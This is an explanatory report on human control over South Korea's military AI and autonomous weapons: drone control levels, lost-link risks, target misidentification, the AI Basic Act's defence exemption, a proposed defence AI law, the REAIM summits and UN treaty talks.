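At UN talks in September 2025, Pakistan proposed a definition of human control over the use of force that separates judgement from control. Judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the likely harm to civilians is excessive and whether the attacker has done what is feasible to reduce it. Control means being able to act on those decisions by starting, changing or stopping an attack. Setting limits in advance on area, duration and type of target also counts as control, according to Hankyoreh21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026).

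Under the strictest arrangement, the machine may find the target and aim, but a person must approve each attack before the machine fires. Specialists call this having a human "in the loop".

With a human "on the loop", the machine can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The person can prevent a mistaken attack only if they have time to notice the mistake and a working link to the machine.

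When humans are "out of the loop", the machine operates without them once someone has switched it on. A landmine is a simple example that needs no AI. A soldier decides where to lay it, and it then explodes under whoever steps on it.

### Attack drones and the border fence

The table applies these distinctions to equipment the military is buying, testing or planning. The ministry has not published its own classification, so this one is based on how such machines generally work.

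| System | Who chooses the target | Can a person stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Squad attack drone steered by camera | The pilot | Yes, while the radio link holds |
| Long-range drone sent to fixed coordinates | A planner, before launch | Only if it has a link for recalling it |
| Drone that recognises targets by itself | Software, within limits a person sets | Only with a link and enough time |
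| AI surveillance at the GOP | No target, since the system is unarmed | The soldiers who respond decide whether to shoot |
| Remote weapon station at a guard post | A soldier at a screen | Yes |

Jamming can reduce human control over a drone in mid-flight by cutting its link to the operator. If a drone that is allowed to attack by itself under supervision loses its link, it can return home, land or carry on. If it carries on, nobody is supervising it, even if the rules at take-off required supervision. The instruction for a lost link is therefore one of the most important limits on such a weapon, and the South Korean military does not appear to have published one.

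A long-range drone raises a different problem, because a person chooses the target but possibly long before the drone strikes. The Shahed 136, the Iranian forerunner of K-LUCAS, cruises at roughly 180 kilometres an hour. It would take about 100 minutes to reach a target 300 kilometres away, long enough for a military convoy to leave a car park and for civilians to arrive.

Recognition software can also choose the wrong person. Hankyoreh21 gives the example of an AI trained to identify fighters with rifles that has instead learned to look for people holding something long and thin. It might attack a civilian with an umbrella or crutches. A soldier checking the video would often see the difference if the picture was clear and there was time to look.

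The planned border system only raises alarms, so people still decide whether to use force. But if engineers connected the AI's classifications to the remotely operated guns due for testing at some rebuilt guard posts, the surveillance system would become part of a weapon with little new hardware.

In 2010, South Korea tested an armed sentry robot, the SGR-A1, in the DMZ. Its maker, Samsung Techwin (now Hanwha Aerospace), said a person had to authorise firing, but published descriptions disagreed about whether the robot also had an automatic mode.

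### What South Korean law requires

The AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Article 4 exempts AI developed or used solely for national defence or security, and a presidential decree specifies which systems qualify, according to a summary from NYCU, a university in Taiwan.

The word "solely" matters for civilian drones certified under the K-Blue scheme. A company that sells the same recognition software to farmers and to the army has not developed it solely for defence. The act would probably still cover the civilian version but exempt the army's use of it.

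Even where the act applies, it would not prevent much. It focuses on "high-impact" AI in fields such as healthcare, energy and public services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. The law firm Shin & Kim notes that, unlike the European Union's AI Act, the South Korean act bans no type of AI outright. The science ministry enforces it and can impose fines of up to 30 million won (about $22,500), a small sum for an arms manufacturer. In a 2025 report on South Korea, the Association for Progressive Communications and the digital rights group Jinbonet criticised the act's defence exemption, lack of bans and weak penalties.

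On 27 January 2026, 33 members of the ruling party and the largest opposition party submitted a separate bill for defence, the Act on National Defense Artificial Intelligence, according to MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026). It would establish a national strategy for developing defence AI and a legal framework for using it. Those aims do not specify whether a person would have to approve each attack, or who could check that the military complied.

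The defence ministry told parliament on 7 October that it wanted the bill passed by the end of the year, Yi Jong-yoon reported. Kang Shin-chul, who had replaced Ahn Gyu-back as defence minister, presented the plan. The ministry said the law would help make AI safe and reliable in development and use. Support from both main parties should help the bill, though little of the year is left.

Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of the presidential AI strategy committee, said in November that ministries should keep their own AI laws consistent with one another, with the AI Basic Act at the centre, according to *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”* (Cho Byeo-ri, 2026). This gives the defence ministry little guidance on weapons, since the Act exempts them.

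The ministry has done more to organise its AI work than to publish limits on it. It has created an AI planning bureau and an assistant minister's post. It also planned to open five secure sites in October where companies could work with military data. *국방부, '소버린 AI'·국방AI법으로 신뢰 기반 구축 나선다* (Oh Dong-ryong, 2026) reports that in September the ministry named home-grown "sovereign AI" and the proposed law as foundations for trustworthy military AI. Domestic software reduces dependence on foreign suppliers, but being domestic does not make a model less likely to mistake a harmless object for a weapon.

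South Korea does not appear to have published a written standard on autonomous weapons for designers and commanders, as the United States has. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires testing and requires that people be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. It does not ban autonomous weapons, and because it is only a department policy, a later government can rewrite it.

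International law sets some limits. South Korea joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions in 1982, and Article 36 requires it to check whether each new weapon would break international law. The government carries out this review itself and does not have to publish the result. South Korean courts can try war crimes under a 2007 law, but prosecutors generally have to prove intent, so they would struggle to convict a commander whose drone mistook a civilian for a target.

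### The Seoul summit

South Korea has been a leader in writing voluntary rules. In September 2024 it hosted the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which drew 1,952 participants from 96 countries. Sixty-one countries endorsed the summit's "Blueprint for Action", according to *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that China did not sign and that the document is not legally binding.

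The Blueprint covers all military AI, including intelligence, training and logistics, so it is relevant to border cameras as well as drones. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, highlighted the Blueprint's support for legal reviews of military AI and careful data management. The Blueprint's clearest provision for human control concerns the use of nuclear weapons, which South Korea does not have, so the country gave up nothing by agreeing to it.

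The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, won less support. Of the 85 countries present, 35 endorsed its declaration, including South Korea but not the United States or China.

### South Korea at the United Nations

In 2024 South Korea and the Netherlands sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI, which asked governments for their views but set no limits. South Korea's position on autonomous weapons has been close to that of its ally, the United States. In 2023 it joined the United States, Japan and four other countries in proposing draft articles based on existing law. Also that year, it voted for a General Assembly resolution that called for action on autonomous weapons.

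The main negotiations take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. An expert group finished three years of work there in September 2026. Hankyoreh21 found that several specific safeguards in the group's June draft were missing from its final report. Some of those safeguards would have affected the weapons South Korea is developing.

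One deleted provision would have barred a weapon from significantly changing its targets without a person's approval. Under that rule, a swarm that reassigns attacks after losing a drone might have needed an operator's consent each time. Another deleted provision would have limited how many attacks a weapon could carry out by itself.

A third would have required a legal review after any change that affected how a weapon identifies or attacks targets. If the military updated its drones as often as Ukraine does, roughly four to nine times a year, and each update changed target recognition, it would need a permanent team of lawyers and testers. Maintaining that team would be a burden, but an update can introduce a fault that the first review could not have found.

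On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a General Assembly committee to move to negotiations on "an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. Only the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine countries abstained (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). South Korea therefore did not vote against the resolution. But a vote in favour did not commit a country to a treaty, because an "instrument" can also be a set of voluntary guidelines. During the Geneva review conference in November, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument, far fewer than the 163 that had backed the resolution.

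At a UN arms conference, a Peruvian ambassador proposed completing a draft treaty on autonomous weapons by 2028. The conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons will therefore bind South Korea when it starts spending the 2027 budget.

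### The argument over binding limits

Kwak Ki-ho, who heads the AI institute of the state weapons research agency, argues that the outcome of future wars will depend on how fast an army can connect its data, make decisions and use scattered weapons as one force. He called the adoption of AI "a matter of survival" (Jung Hyun-jung, 2026, *미래전 승패는 무기 아닌 데이터…국방 AX, 선택 아닌 생존의 문제*). His argument is about AI in general, but it also counts against any rule that makes a weapon wait for human approval.

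North Korea, the likely enemy, is a further reason for caution. It voted against the October resolution and does not belong to the Geneva convention, so a new protocol would bind the South but not the North. Supporters of a treaty can answer that the laws of war already require South Korea to protect civilians even if North Korea does not.

Opponents in Geneva also complained that terms such as "traceability" were unclear. A delegate from the University of Nottingham replied with engineering definitions. Traceability, for instance, means recording a weapon's inputs, outputs and actions so that investigators can reconstruct them. The final report left the term out. Moon A-young of the South Korean peace group Peacemomo, who watched the talks, said the omission weakened the basis for investigating accidents. Her point is persuasive, because a log costs little and does not slow a weapon down.

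Kim Myung-joo, who heads South Korea's AI Safety Institute, accepts that weapons will become more autonomous. But he doubts that giving a person the final approval is enough, because a commander with little time may just accept the AI's recommendation. He told a seminar in September that people must be able to refuse the AI's advice in practice and to shut it down, according to Kim Dong-won (2026), in *[현장] 김명주 AI안전연구소장 "국방 AI, 자율성 커질수록 '멈출 장치' 필요"*. He wants designers to include an emergency stop that works from outside the weapon, along with decision records and third-party tests. The AI Basic Act already provides for an emergency stop function, he noted, but its defence exemption excludes such weapons.

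In *Ethical Considerations of Autonomous System Attack UAVs and How to Overcome Them* (2024), Kim Han-su, an army major, proposed an "ethical governor", a program inside an attack drone that checks during the mission whether the drone is obeying the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Such a program could reliably block an attack outside a permitted area, but it would be much weaker against mistaken identity. If the drone's camera software labelled a man with crutches as a fighter, the governor would check the rules against a false description. Kim Myung-joo said that a military AI with complete built-in ethics was still impossible.

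The arms manufacturers Hanwha Systems and LIG D&A said at a navy seminar in June that people should keep the final decision, according to Choi Ran (2026), in *미래 해군, AI 기반 유·무인 전투체계 갖춰야⋯사람 결정권도 중요*. In 2018 more than 50 foreign researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean science university, over its joint AI weapons centre with Hanwha Systems. They ended it after KAIST's president promised not to develop autonomous weapons that lacked meaningful human control.

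The shortage of soldiers could undermine such promises, even if no one formally drops them, because each person may have to supervise more drones. If each drone proposes an attack every ten minutes, a person supervising five drones has two minutes to assess each proposal. With 20 drones, that falls to 30 seconds. A person still approves every attack, but the approval is a weaker safeguard when there is less time to assess it.

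Keeping the longer check would not need many extra people. Keeping 3,000 drones in the air would take 1,800 supervisors if each handled five drones, or 450 if each handled 20. The difference of 1,350 people is about 0.4 per cent of the 350,000 active troops planned for 2040. In a real attack many drones would find targets at once, so the true number would be higher, and supervisors would need skills that are already scarce. Even so, if one person can safely manage five drones, the shortage of soldiers is a weak excuse for abandoning human approval.

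With fewer supervisors, fewer people could also refuse an order. After President Yoon declared martial law in December 2024, the ministry decided to amend the law on military service to give soldiers the right to refuse unlawful orders. Only soldiers could use that right, so the protection depends on how many of them must still agree before an armed robot fires.
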